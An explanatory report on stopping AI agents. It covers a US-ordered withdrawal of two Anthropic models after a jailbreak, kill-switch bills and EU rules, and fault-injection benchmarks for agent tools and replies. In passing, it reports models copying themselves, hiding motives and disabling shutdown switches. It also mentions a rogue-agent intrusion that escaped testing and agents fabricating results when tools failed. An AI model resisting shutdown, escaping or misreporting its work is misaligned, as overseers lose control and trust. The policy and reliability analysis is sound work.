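A company that supplies an AI model can stop every agent that depends on it, wherever those agents run, by refusing their requests. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a US government order that concerned only some users. The United States had no law on stopping AI systems, so the government used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive goods and technology. Members of Congress have since proposed several shutdown laws, and the European Union's AI Act already contains a stop requirement.

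### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Perez, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Unlike Mythos, Fable had classifiers (programs that sort requests by subject) that passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

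Three days later, at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

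The government has not published the directive or its legal basis, so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic. The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The best argument for acting quickly is probably that a jailbreak that worked broadly could have let anyone use Fable for tasks that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos's vetted users.

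Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company knew of no resulting harm. It also argued that no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to others would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

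Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account against the government's evidence, but the way the models returned suggests that the problem was narrow. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated jailbreak, and the government restored access in stages, first loosening restrictions on Mythos in late June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Perez also mentions a commitment to protocols for future releases. None of these conditions existed in law beforehand, so customers could not estimate how long the stop would last.

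In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The request rested only on voluntary agreements, but OpenAI complied under protest. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models before release, but expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

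### The broadest stop and the least selective

Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption but did not say what happened to their agents. If the online shop's refund agent had been running on Fable 5, Anthropic would have refused its next prompt even if the agent had just sent a £40 payment. This would have been a hard stop for the shop, because Anthropic had no way to know that a refund was half finished.

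A shop can stop one agent with a kill switch at its own gateway, but a provider that withdraws a model stops every agent that uses it, across all customers, including agents that have caused no problems. The provider can suspend a single account if the problem is limited to that account. But a problem with the model affects every customer who uses it, and the provider often cannot tell from their requests which customers could safely continue.

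The June order applied only to some users, but Anthropic had to stop the models for everyone because it had not verified its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have let Anthropic keep the models running for Americans, but it would have had to collect and verify users' nationality, and many users might not want that.

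The evidence required for a stop should also depend on how selective the stop is. Suppose a withdrawal would prevent £100 million of damage, and an unnecessary one would cost customers £50 million in total. By the earlier formula, *C* / (*C* + *D*), the provider should be at least 33% sure that the model is dangerous (50 / 150). If it can limit the stop to accounts that bear 1% of that cost, and still prevent the damage, the threshold falls to about 0.5% (0.5 / 100.5). A government that can order only a total shutdown therefore needs much better evidence than one that can order a partial shutdown.

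Even after a complete withdrawal, tool calls from the model's last reply keep running, as they do after a block at a model gateway. Agents that use other models also keep running. If the developer has published the weights, people who downloaded them can still run the model on their own machines.

### Preparing for the loss of a model

Suppose the shop receives 300 refund requests a day. Without its agent, 5,700 would pile up in 19 days. If one employee can settle 50 a day, the shop would need six employees to keep up. A second model that could settle 80% of the requests would leave 60 a day, slightly more than one employee can settle.

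The shop's choice of second model depends on which kind of stop it wants to be able to work through. Another Anthropic model would have been enough in June, because the directive named only two models. If a stop covered everything Anthropic offers, the shop would need a different provider. A government worried about a capability that many models share might restrict several providers at once. A model on the shop's own servers would keep working in all these cases unless the order also applied to the shop, but it may be less capable, and the shop would have to maintain it.

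A replacement model may behave differently even with the same instructions and tools. After a payment times out, for example, it might repeat the payment where the old model would have checked first. The shop should therefore run its usual test tasks on the replacement before it has to switch. It could also give the replacement fewer permissions, letting it look up orders and draft refunds while an employee approves the payments.

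Automatic switching between models can defeat a kill switch. If the shop blocks the refund agent at its model gateway because the agent is paying the wrong people, a program that treats the block as an outage will continue the work with the second model. The shop should therefore put all its models behind the same gateway, and a deliberate block should cover all of them. The program should switch models only when the gateway reports an outage.

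The shop also has to plan for the first model's return. Fable 5 came back with an extra classifier, which might block some requests that the model had accepted before. The shop should repeat its tests before switching back, and reconcile unfinished refunds as it would after any other stop.

### What the laws and bills require

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, but probably not a shop's refund agent. Article 26(5) requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to suspend use in some circumstances. The EU's Omnibus law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

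Three U.S. bills deal directly with stopping AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let the government order shutdowns, the AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision with companies, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would create standards for organisations that use agents. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Who must be able to stop what | Who decides on a stop | On what evidence | When operation may resume |
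|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state | The people overseeing it | No set threshold | No rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployers must suspend use of a high-risk system | The deployer | Reason to think that the system may pose a risk even when people follow its instructions | No rule |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers must be able to cut off users or shut down their models | The provider, or the Secretary of Homeland Security by emergency order | For an emergency order, a "covered incident" that has already occurred | No rule, but the company can appeal |
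| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models must build in a kill switch | The developer | The sponsor speaks of a system that has become uncontrollable | The sponsor has described no rule |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations would get guidance on revoking an agent's access at any time | The organisation | Its own monitoring | Depends on the future standards |

"Safe state" is the hardest phrase in the EU provisions to apply to an agent. An industrial robot can reach one by standing still, but an agent that stops after making a payment and before recording it leaves the accounts wrong. Perez also criticises the Act for leaving open who may stop a system, when, and who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

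The AI Kill Switch Act would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would need to be able to stop a model from generating replies, suspend a particular user or pattern of use, and shut the model down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to a backup.

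An emergency order would require a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

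The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

This bill would probably not have authorised the June directive. Finding a jailbreak would not count as a covered incident unless the model then caused damage on that scale or its operator lost control of it. Officials could still use the government's export-control powers, which the bill would not remove.

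The bill might not cover the Hugging Face intrusion either, because covered incidents must occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began in an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill's main example of structured testing is red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception ended once the agents left the test environment. The government would still have to show that the bill applies to a model that nobody outside the company could use. The bill would be clearer if it counted any harm to outsiders, however that harm began.

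Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has threatened to be "Mr. Veto", as Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for some AI rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

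Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September through a procedure that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate never voted on the bill itself.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is closest to the everyday needs of a business like the shop. Within a year of its passage, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would have to publish standards for finding, checking and controlling agents. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* lists guidance on keeping a continuous inventory of agents and on denying or revoking an agent's access at any time. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, adds logs that reveal any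 tampering. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press federal contractors to meet them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the bill on 16 September as not yet formally introduced, but five days later IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* described it as introduced.

Another proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the government act earlier than the AI Kill Switch Act would. WLRN reports that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Acting earlier could prevent damage, but the decision would rely on a prediction, which is harder for a court to check than an incident that has happened.

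California's S.B. 1047, which predated all of these bills, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume.

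His incident review began with about 1,400 cases, which two language models from different companies classified independently under rules he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213, of which roughly 80% had no stop. Where a stop had been possible but absent, he looked at whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal authority or an institution to exercise it, while for physical harms and agentic systems it was mostly technical capacity.

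Fixing the rules beforehand prevented Perez from adjusting the categories to suit his argument, and using two models reduced the influence of one model's quirks. But the models can agree and still be wrong. For example, if a news report omits that a company withdrew its chatbot, both may record that nobody stopped it. Identifying what was missing is harder still, because it means judging a stop that never happened.

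Two coders can also agree often by chance when one answer is common. If each picked "no stop" at random for 80% of incidents, they would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Researchers therefore use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which compares the actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (actual − expected) / (1 − expected)

If actual agreement were 90% (an invented figure), kappa would be (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69, which is good but less impressive than 90% sounds.

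Excluding about 190 incidents probably made less difference. The share without a stop would fall to about 69% if somebody had stopped the AI in all of them, and rise to about 83% if nobody had.

A larger problem is that collections of incidents leave out most successful stops. Suppose 1,000 AI systems malfunction dangerously, and people stop 500 before any harm occurs, stop 100 after harm begins, and never stop the other 400. A collection of the 500 harmful incidents would show that 80% were never stopped, but the true share for all 1,000 systems is 40%. Perez's result is therefore evidence that nobody stopped the system in many known cases of harm, but it doesn't show that people fail to stop four in five dangerous systems.

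### Should the law require a switch?

Lieu argues that a switch should be mandatory because AI has begun to take actions as well as answer questions. Perez's finding about agents supports a duty to build one, since a legal order achieves little if nobody has the technical means to carry it out. Congress set a precedent in 1893, when it required railways to fit continuous brakes to interstate trains so that the driver could control their speed.

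A law could also improve on the secret directive the government used in June, which had no published standard of evidence and no stated conditions for the model's return. The companies' own promises do not fill this gap. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord six technology executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary and focuses on measures such as safety audits.

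Critics worry first about the services that depend on a model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern for businesses, and Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require this unless the software itself met the bill's thresholds. But software below the thresholds may run on a model that meets them, and it would then stop when the model stopped. The bill would require orders to be proportionate, and the Secretary would have to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. These requirements would help only if the provider could restrict a stop to some users and the hospital had tested its backup.

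Another objection is that a provider's switch does not reach every copy of a model. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that advanced models may resist a shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and reports that models have already tried all three. People can also run published weights without the developer's help. To address this, Perez would require a means of stopping at every point where somebody can halt an agentic system, and would allow emergency orders against infrastructure companies as well as developers. A company that rents out servers could then switch off a copy that the developer cannot reach, if somebody could find it. A provider's switch would still be useful against the many agents that depend on the provider's service.

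The government could also misuse the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* objects that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government is more likely to misuse it than to end an emergency with it.

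The AI Kill Switch Act contains some protection against this. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, and a company can ask a federal appeals court to review it within 60 days. The company can also ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company could therefore lose its main product for a week while it waits for a decision from the same official who gave the order. The bill also does not require the Secretary to show the company the evidence, which was one of Anthropic's main complaints in June. Requiring this, and having each order expire on a set date unless the Secretary renews it, would make misuse harder without delaying an urgent stop.

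Kennedy's bill leaves the switch with the companies, which avoids the danger of government misuse. But a company may hesitate to withdraw a product that earns it a lot of money, and its staff may misjudge a warning, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face intrusion. An outside authority would be most useful in those cases.

Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", where companies do only what the law requires. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to this criticism because it requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but not to rehearse using it. The audit comes only after an order, so a company could discover during an emergency that it cannot carry out the stop, or can do so only by cutting off everyone. Requiring companies to rehearse by suspending and restoring a small group of test accounts could reveal such problems beforehand, with little disruption to customers.

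## Faults in tools: ReliabilityBench and MCP-Injector

Operators can rehearse tool failures as well as stops. Two research systems do this with a fault injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and makes some calls go wrong. ReliabilityBench makes individual calls fail at random, while MCP-Injector imitates failures that developers have reported in real tools.

### One call through the injector

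Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, wraps each tool in an injector, so neither the agent nor the tool has to change. (The paper carries the date January 2025 but appeared in January 2026.) Suppose the refund agent looks up order 4471 through this injector at its medium setting, where 17.5% of calls go wrong:

1. The injector receives the call and draws a random number between 0 and 1.
2. It uses the number to select a fault, or none. One simple way is to give each fault a slice of the range. Timeouts make up a quarter of the faults at this setting, so they would get the numbers from 0 to about 0.044. Rate limits, where a tool refuses a call because it has had too many, would get the next slice of the same size. Truncated replies, changed data formats and outdated data would share the rest, up to 0.175.
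3. If the fault is one that a retry can overcome, such as a timeout, the injector returns an error message and never calls the order system.
4. If a retry cannot overcome the fault, as with a changed data format, the injector calls the order system and alters the result before passing it on.
5. If the number is above 0.175, the agent gets the real result.

The third step makes the test easier than real life. Because the injector never calls the tool, a payment that times out has not happened, and repeating it is always safe. An agent that repeats every failed payment would do well in this test but pay some real customers twice. To catch that, the shop needs an injector that makes the payment in a test account and then discards the confirmation.

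The injector draws a new number for each call, so longer tasks meet more faults. At the medium setting, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.825² = 32% for a run with two calls and 62% for a run with five. One agent can also meet fewer faults than another by chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reduces this problem by using the same set of random seeds (starting points for the random numbers) for every system it compares.

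### Judging success by the end state

ReliabilityBench scores a run by checking the state of the outside system, not what the agent writes at the end. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The run succeeds if the $300 flight, not the $500 one, is confirmed in Bob's name.

Checking the text would be less reliable because it could miss a silent failure, and because two correct runs can use different words and tool calls. The end state should be the same in both runs, even if the customer words her request differently. Gupta's benchmark tests this by rewording the request without changing its meaning, then applying the same check.

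An end-state check catches only the errors its author anticipated. If it tests only whether the customer received £40, a run that paid her £80 might pass, so the shop should also count the payments and confirm that nothing else changed. The shop needs a separate check on what the agent tells customers. Kraishan (2026) points out in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that a wrong value the agent only reads can change its report without changing the outside system.

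Some tasks also have more than one acceptable end state. Kraishan compared each run with a fault to a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a different end state after a fault doesn't show that the fault caused it. Gupta avoids this problem by writing a check for each task, which works when someone can specify the right result in advance.

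### The reliability surface

Gupta combines three sources of failure in one measure, the reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average of pass^k over all tasks, with requests reworded at level ε and faults injected at level λ

Here pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. At ε = 0 the request has its original wording. At 0.1 the benchmark swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the details, and at 0.2 it also adds irrelevant information and corrections partway through. At λ = 0 no tool fails, and λ = 0.2 is the medium setting described above. For a fixed *k*, R can be plotted as a height over ε and λ, which is why Gupta calls it a surface. An operator who needs a success rate of at least 90% could look for where the surface drops below 90%.

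The experiment used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct is the ordinary agent loop with brief reasoning written by the model before each tool call. In Reflexion, the model also writes down what went wrong after a failure and uses these notes when it tries again.

The 20 tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model attempted every task at three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, in both designs, and repeated each combination twice, for 480 episodes (Gupta's word for runs) per model. Another 320 episodes compared individual kinds of fault, bringing the total to 1,280. All of them together cost less than $10, so even a small company could afford a test of this size.

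Rewording alone reduced Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Gupta reports that injected faults lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, although a statistical test is needed to tell whether this difference is more than chance. Reflexion made 1.8 extra calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct. Gupta suspects that the added reflection creates more chances for mistakes.

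The paper's slopes for faults seem to have the wrong unit. It reports declines in success of −0.38 and −0.50 "per 0.1 λ", but success falls by 0.075 and 0.10 when λ rises by 0.2, which gives slopes of about that size per whole unit of λ (0.075 / 0.2 = 0.375 and 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.50). For each 0.1 increase in λ, success falls by about 4 and 5 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that the two declines are exactly the same size as those from rewording, where ReAct fell from 97.5% to 90.0% and Reflexion from 96.3% to 86.3%. This could be a coincidence or a mix-up in the paper. In the separate comparison of fault types, agents facing a mixture of faults at the same level still succeeded in 96.25% of episodes, so the faults may have reduced success by much less than 7.5 or 10 points.

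In that comparison, rate limits were the most harmful fault, with 93.75% success, and timeouts the least, with 98.75%. Each figure comes from 80 episodes, so these are 75 and 79 successes. How the agents failed is more informative than the ranking, because after a rate limit some abandoned the task when they could have waited and tried again.

### Faults taken from reported incidents

Gupta chose the mixture of faults by hand. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its mixture on problems that developers reported in 1,774 public code repositories for Model Context Protocol (MCP) software. Under this standard, an agent's program sends a server a tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result or an error.

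GPT-4o sorted 57,240 discussions from these repositories and found 14,829 failures. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand as a check. The team built a mixture of faults from the results. About 71% are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed results that arrive without an error, and 10% are delays or calls that never get a reply.

Their injector, MCP-Injector, acts as a tool server towards the agent and as a client towards the real server. It also controls how long each fault lasts:

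- A permanent fault recurs on every call until somebody repairs the cause. An expired payment key is an example.
- A transient fault affects one call and then disappears, as when a connection drops.
- An intermittent fault comes and goes, like the errors of a server that is overloaded at busy times.

An agent has to respond differently to transient and permanent faults, because repeating the call usually overcomes a transient fault but not a permanent one. About 91% of the faults in the mixture are permanent, partly because people rarely report a tool that worked on the second try. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the mixture a stress profile, and it does not show how often real tools fail.

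In most runs the injector selected one permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every later call to any tool, so the test was harsher than that percentage suggests. The agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. This is a much larger drop than in ReliabilityBench, but many of these agents had no working tools. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were not permanent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about recovery from brief failures.

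A low score also doesn't always mean bad behaviour. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, and it gave zero to an agent that reported it could not reach a map search and offered to try another approach. It gave 9.8 for fulfilling the task to an agent that skipped its tools and converted units from memory. A shop would want the opposite ranking, because its refund agent should report that the payment service is down rather than make up an order total.

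### Are larger models more fault tolerant?

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that larger models do not make agents more fault-tolerant. They tested two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three agent programs on 25 tasks, with three repetitions. The researchers repeated this setup without the injector, with an injector that passed everything through unchanged, and with an injector that introduced faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Scores with the pass-through injector did not differ significantly from scores without it.

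The main evidence is the share of its fault-free score that each model kept when its tools failed. The larger model's share was 0.9 percentage points lower, a negligible difference, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 39 points lower to 37 points higher. The experiment therefore found no advantage for the larger model but could not rule out a large one. The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults, 91.1% against 95.6%, but that difference could be due to chance too.

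The test also gave the larger model little opportunity to do better. The tasks were easy for both models, so even without faults the larger one scored only 8.37 against the smaller one's 8.13. When every tool is broken, a more capable model may have nothing useful to do.

Other studies suggest that using a larger model helps, but not very much. *When Tools Fail* (2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark in which some tasks have routes around a broken tool. It found that fault tolerance improves with model size 3.66 times more slowly than general task performance. Woo and colleagues, also using ToolMaze, found that when a tool failed temporarily, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters passed 2.7% of runs, while two models of 32 and 70 billion passed 45.0%, although the larger models attempted only half as many tasks. Before moving to a larger model, an operator should therefore repeat the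 fault tests as well as the ordinary ones.

The program around the model may also matter. In MCP-Injector's tests, one program switched to a different tool after 68% of failures, while the other two stopped using tools after nearly half of theirs. Agents built with LangChain, a widely used framework, finished the most runs. But the evidence that one program tolerates faults better is weak, partly because the program that switched tools also made more calls and so encountered more faults. In the reasoning that the researchers examined, the models never correctly identified whether a fault was permanent or temporary. They tended to treat the fault as a mistake in their call and try a slightly different one.

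### The same error in a different place

If models cannot identify the type of error, the program can give them that information. Woo and colleagues tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a failed call, the program added a note that repeated the error and gave one sentence of advice. The advice was to repeat the call if the error was temporary, to correct the arguments if they were wrong, and to stop and tell the user if the agent lacked permission.

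The position of the note mattered for some models. In one version, the program left the failed call in the conversation and added the note after it, as a new message in the user's role. In another, it deleted the failed call and attached the same note to the user's original request. Most models did about equally well with both, but Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a permanent error in 100% of cases with the new message and in only 2% with the failed call deleted. With no note, it had stopped in 95%. A developer who deleted failed calls to save space could therefore break an agent that had been handling them correctly.

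Woo and colleagues then built the version with the new message into the software that runs the model. This change raised the pass rate on ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones.

Another test used a coding agent whose data source refused access. Without the notes, the agent wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, although it had no data. With the notes, it never did so, and it reported the problem in all 12 runs. This is encouraging, but the test covered only six tasks, each run once with each of two models.

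The quality of the notes depends on the program's diagnosis. Fixed rules based on the wording of each error produced the right advice for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. They misclassified a permanent error as temporary in 3.9% of cases and gave no advice for the rest. A program given the exact fault the test had injected did 17 to 19 points better. Tool developers could help by including in each error message whether a retry can succeed.

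Advice to retry is also dangerous for some tools. Woo and colleagues warn that it could duplicate an action such as a payment, so after a payment times out, the note should instead advise checking whether it went through. They tested the advice with read-only tools and in benchmarks, and did not measure unwanted effects.

### Which faults do the most harm

A missing tool reduces an agent's chance of finishing a task more than a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value does. Kraishan injected these four faults into 24 tasks and tested six models in 1,920 trials. When a tool was missing, only 39.9% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, compared with 63.3% normally. With the other faults, the share stayed close to 60%. The tool was missing for only one call, so some agents gave up on a tool that would have worked again.

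For an agent that handles money, a plausible wrong value is probably worse than a missing tool. Customers wait if the payment tool disappears, and the shop soon finds out, but if the order system returns the wrong total, the agent may pay the wrong amount without anyone noticing. Kraishan's agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of those detections were probably false alarms.

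Other experiments also found that agents handle silent errors poorly. In *When Tools Fail*, recovery was 37.15% lower after silent errors than after explicit ones. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures occurred because agents confidently used incorrect results.

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025), a smaller forerunner of MCP-Injector, tested three OpenAI models on simple questions while slightly altering their tools' answers. The agents gave a wrong answer in more than half of 45 runs. They did much better when the tool's output was obviously garbled, because they ignored it and worked out the answer themselves. Slow replies did no harm in any run, but 28 of 45 runs timed out when a tool never replied. A program can prevent an endless wait by setting its own time limit on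 every call.

An agent cannot always avoid using a wrong value. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the true value in time, too late, or never. If the order system gives the wrong total and the payment service has the right one, a careful agent could notice the difference. If no other tool has the right total, even a perfect agent would pay the wrong amount, and the shop has to fix its tools.

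### Which safeguards the studies tested

The simplest safeguard is to instruct the model to check every tool result, but this made no measurable difference in Kraishan's test. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 59.6% of wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. The test covered only one instruction and one family of models, so better wording might still help.

Models that reason at length before acting did not do better overall either. Their fault detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower than that of ordinary versions from the same families. They were more likely to change their next action after a fault, but they recovered about as often.

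The notes that Woo and colleagues tested helped only with errors that the program can recognise. A silent fault produces no error, so no note appears. On Kraishan's tasks, the notes made no measurable difference even for explicit errors, perhaps because one better decision was not enough to change the outcome of a long task.

For silent faults, Kraishan recommends checking the values as they reach the agent, though the experiment did not test this. The refund agent's program could compare each order total with the amount the customer originally paid, and hold the refund if they differ. This check doesn't depend on the model noticing the fault, but it needs a second source that remains correct when the tool returns a wrong value.

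AgentCheck can test whether such a safeguard works. It records a run with the real tools, then repeats the run with one tool result altered. The developer then switches on the safeguard and runs the agent again with the same fault. While the agent repeats its earlier calls, AgentCheck supplies the recorded results. Once the agent makes a different call, its calls go to the real tools, so the shop should use a test account.

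## Faults in model replies and in messages between agents

A model's reply, like a tool result, can reach an agent damaged. An overloaded server or a dropped connection can cut the reply off or lose it altogether. When several agents share a job, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a damaged reply can also mislead agents whose own models and tools are working normally.

### Changing a reply on its way to the agent

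An agent's program usually requests each reply from the model over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, a project page, describes a fault injector that works at this connection. The developer adds one line of code before the agent runs and another after it, and the agent's own code stays the same. In between, every request takes this route:

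1. The agent's program gives its prompt to the HTTP client, the component that sends web requests.
2. A wrapper around the client forwards the prompt to the model unchanged.
3. The model's reply comes back to the wrapper, which decides whether this call should have a fault.
4. If so, the wrapper alters the reply before passing it to the program.
5. The wrapper saves both versions, so the developer can later compare what the model wrote with what the agent received.

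AgentChaos offers 65 fault settings. Of these, 48 combine one of six faults with one of two targets and one of four timings. The faults are a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off at 30% of its length, garbled characters and the wrong format. Each can affect the text of a reply or the tool call in it. A fault can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or with a 30% chance on each call. Eight more settings imitate compound problems, such as a delay followed by an error, and nine vary when in the run the fault occurs.

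In the example on the package's page, an injected server error arrives as text inside the reply. A program that retries only when the HTTP status indicates a failure might not react to it. Operators should check how their program handles this before drawing conclusions about server errors.

### How a short plan misleads three agents

Suppose the online shop has three agents write the code that calculates refunds. A planner writes a plan, a coder turns it into a program and a reviewer checks the result. The planner's model produces this plan:

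1. Refund the price the customer paid.
2. Subtract any earlier refund on the same order.
3. Send any refund above £200 to an employee.

The injector cuts the reply off 30% of the way through, which leaves only the first line. That line is still a valid plan, so the planner's program sends it on. The coder writes a program that refunds the full price the customer paid. The reviewer checks the program against the plan and approves it because it does everything in the plan. Later, a customer who has already received £15 back on a £40 kettle gets another £40.

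This is a silent failure, and the reviewer's approval makes it harder to find because the shop now has a record of a check that passed. A server error would probably have done less damage, because the planner's program would have detected it, repeated the request and received the whole plan.

The shop could catch the problem by having the reviewer compare the program with the original request as well as the plan, or by having the planner's program check why the reply ended. Model services commonly attach a marker to each reply that shows whether the model finished or reached its length limit. AgentChaos has a separate compound fault that cuts the reply and sets this marker to "length", so its simple truncation fault presumably leaves the marker at "finished". The simple fault therefore imitates damage on the way to the agent, which the marker does not show. Comparing the number of tokens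 the service reports with the text that arrived might reveal this damage.

### Why truncation did more harm than errors

The figures here come from the AgentChaos developers' project and package pages, which give no margins of error. The developers tested five agent systems with four models. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Each figure is an average over many fault settings.

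| System | How its agents work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | In sequence | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | By debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | In conversation, with test runs of the code | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | By repeated revision | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder passes work along a line, like the shop's three agents, and with every model it lost more than twice as much as any other system. This supports the conclusion that a sequence of agents is much more fragile than the alternatives. The data don't support the project page's broader conclusion that a system's structure determines how well it withstands faults and the model does not. The page bases this on the claim that the systems rank in the same order with all four models, but in the table EvoMAC lost the least with Claude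 and the second most with the other three.

The fifth system, Mini-SE, is a single agent with tools. It lost only 0.87 points, but its benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, was not used for the other four. Its small loss may be due to the tasks or to a low initial success rate.

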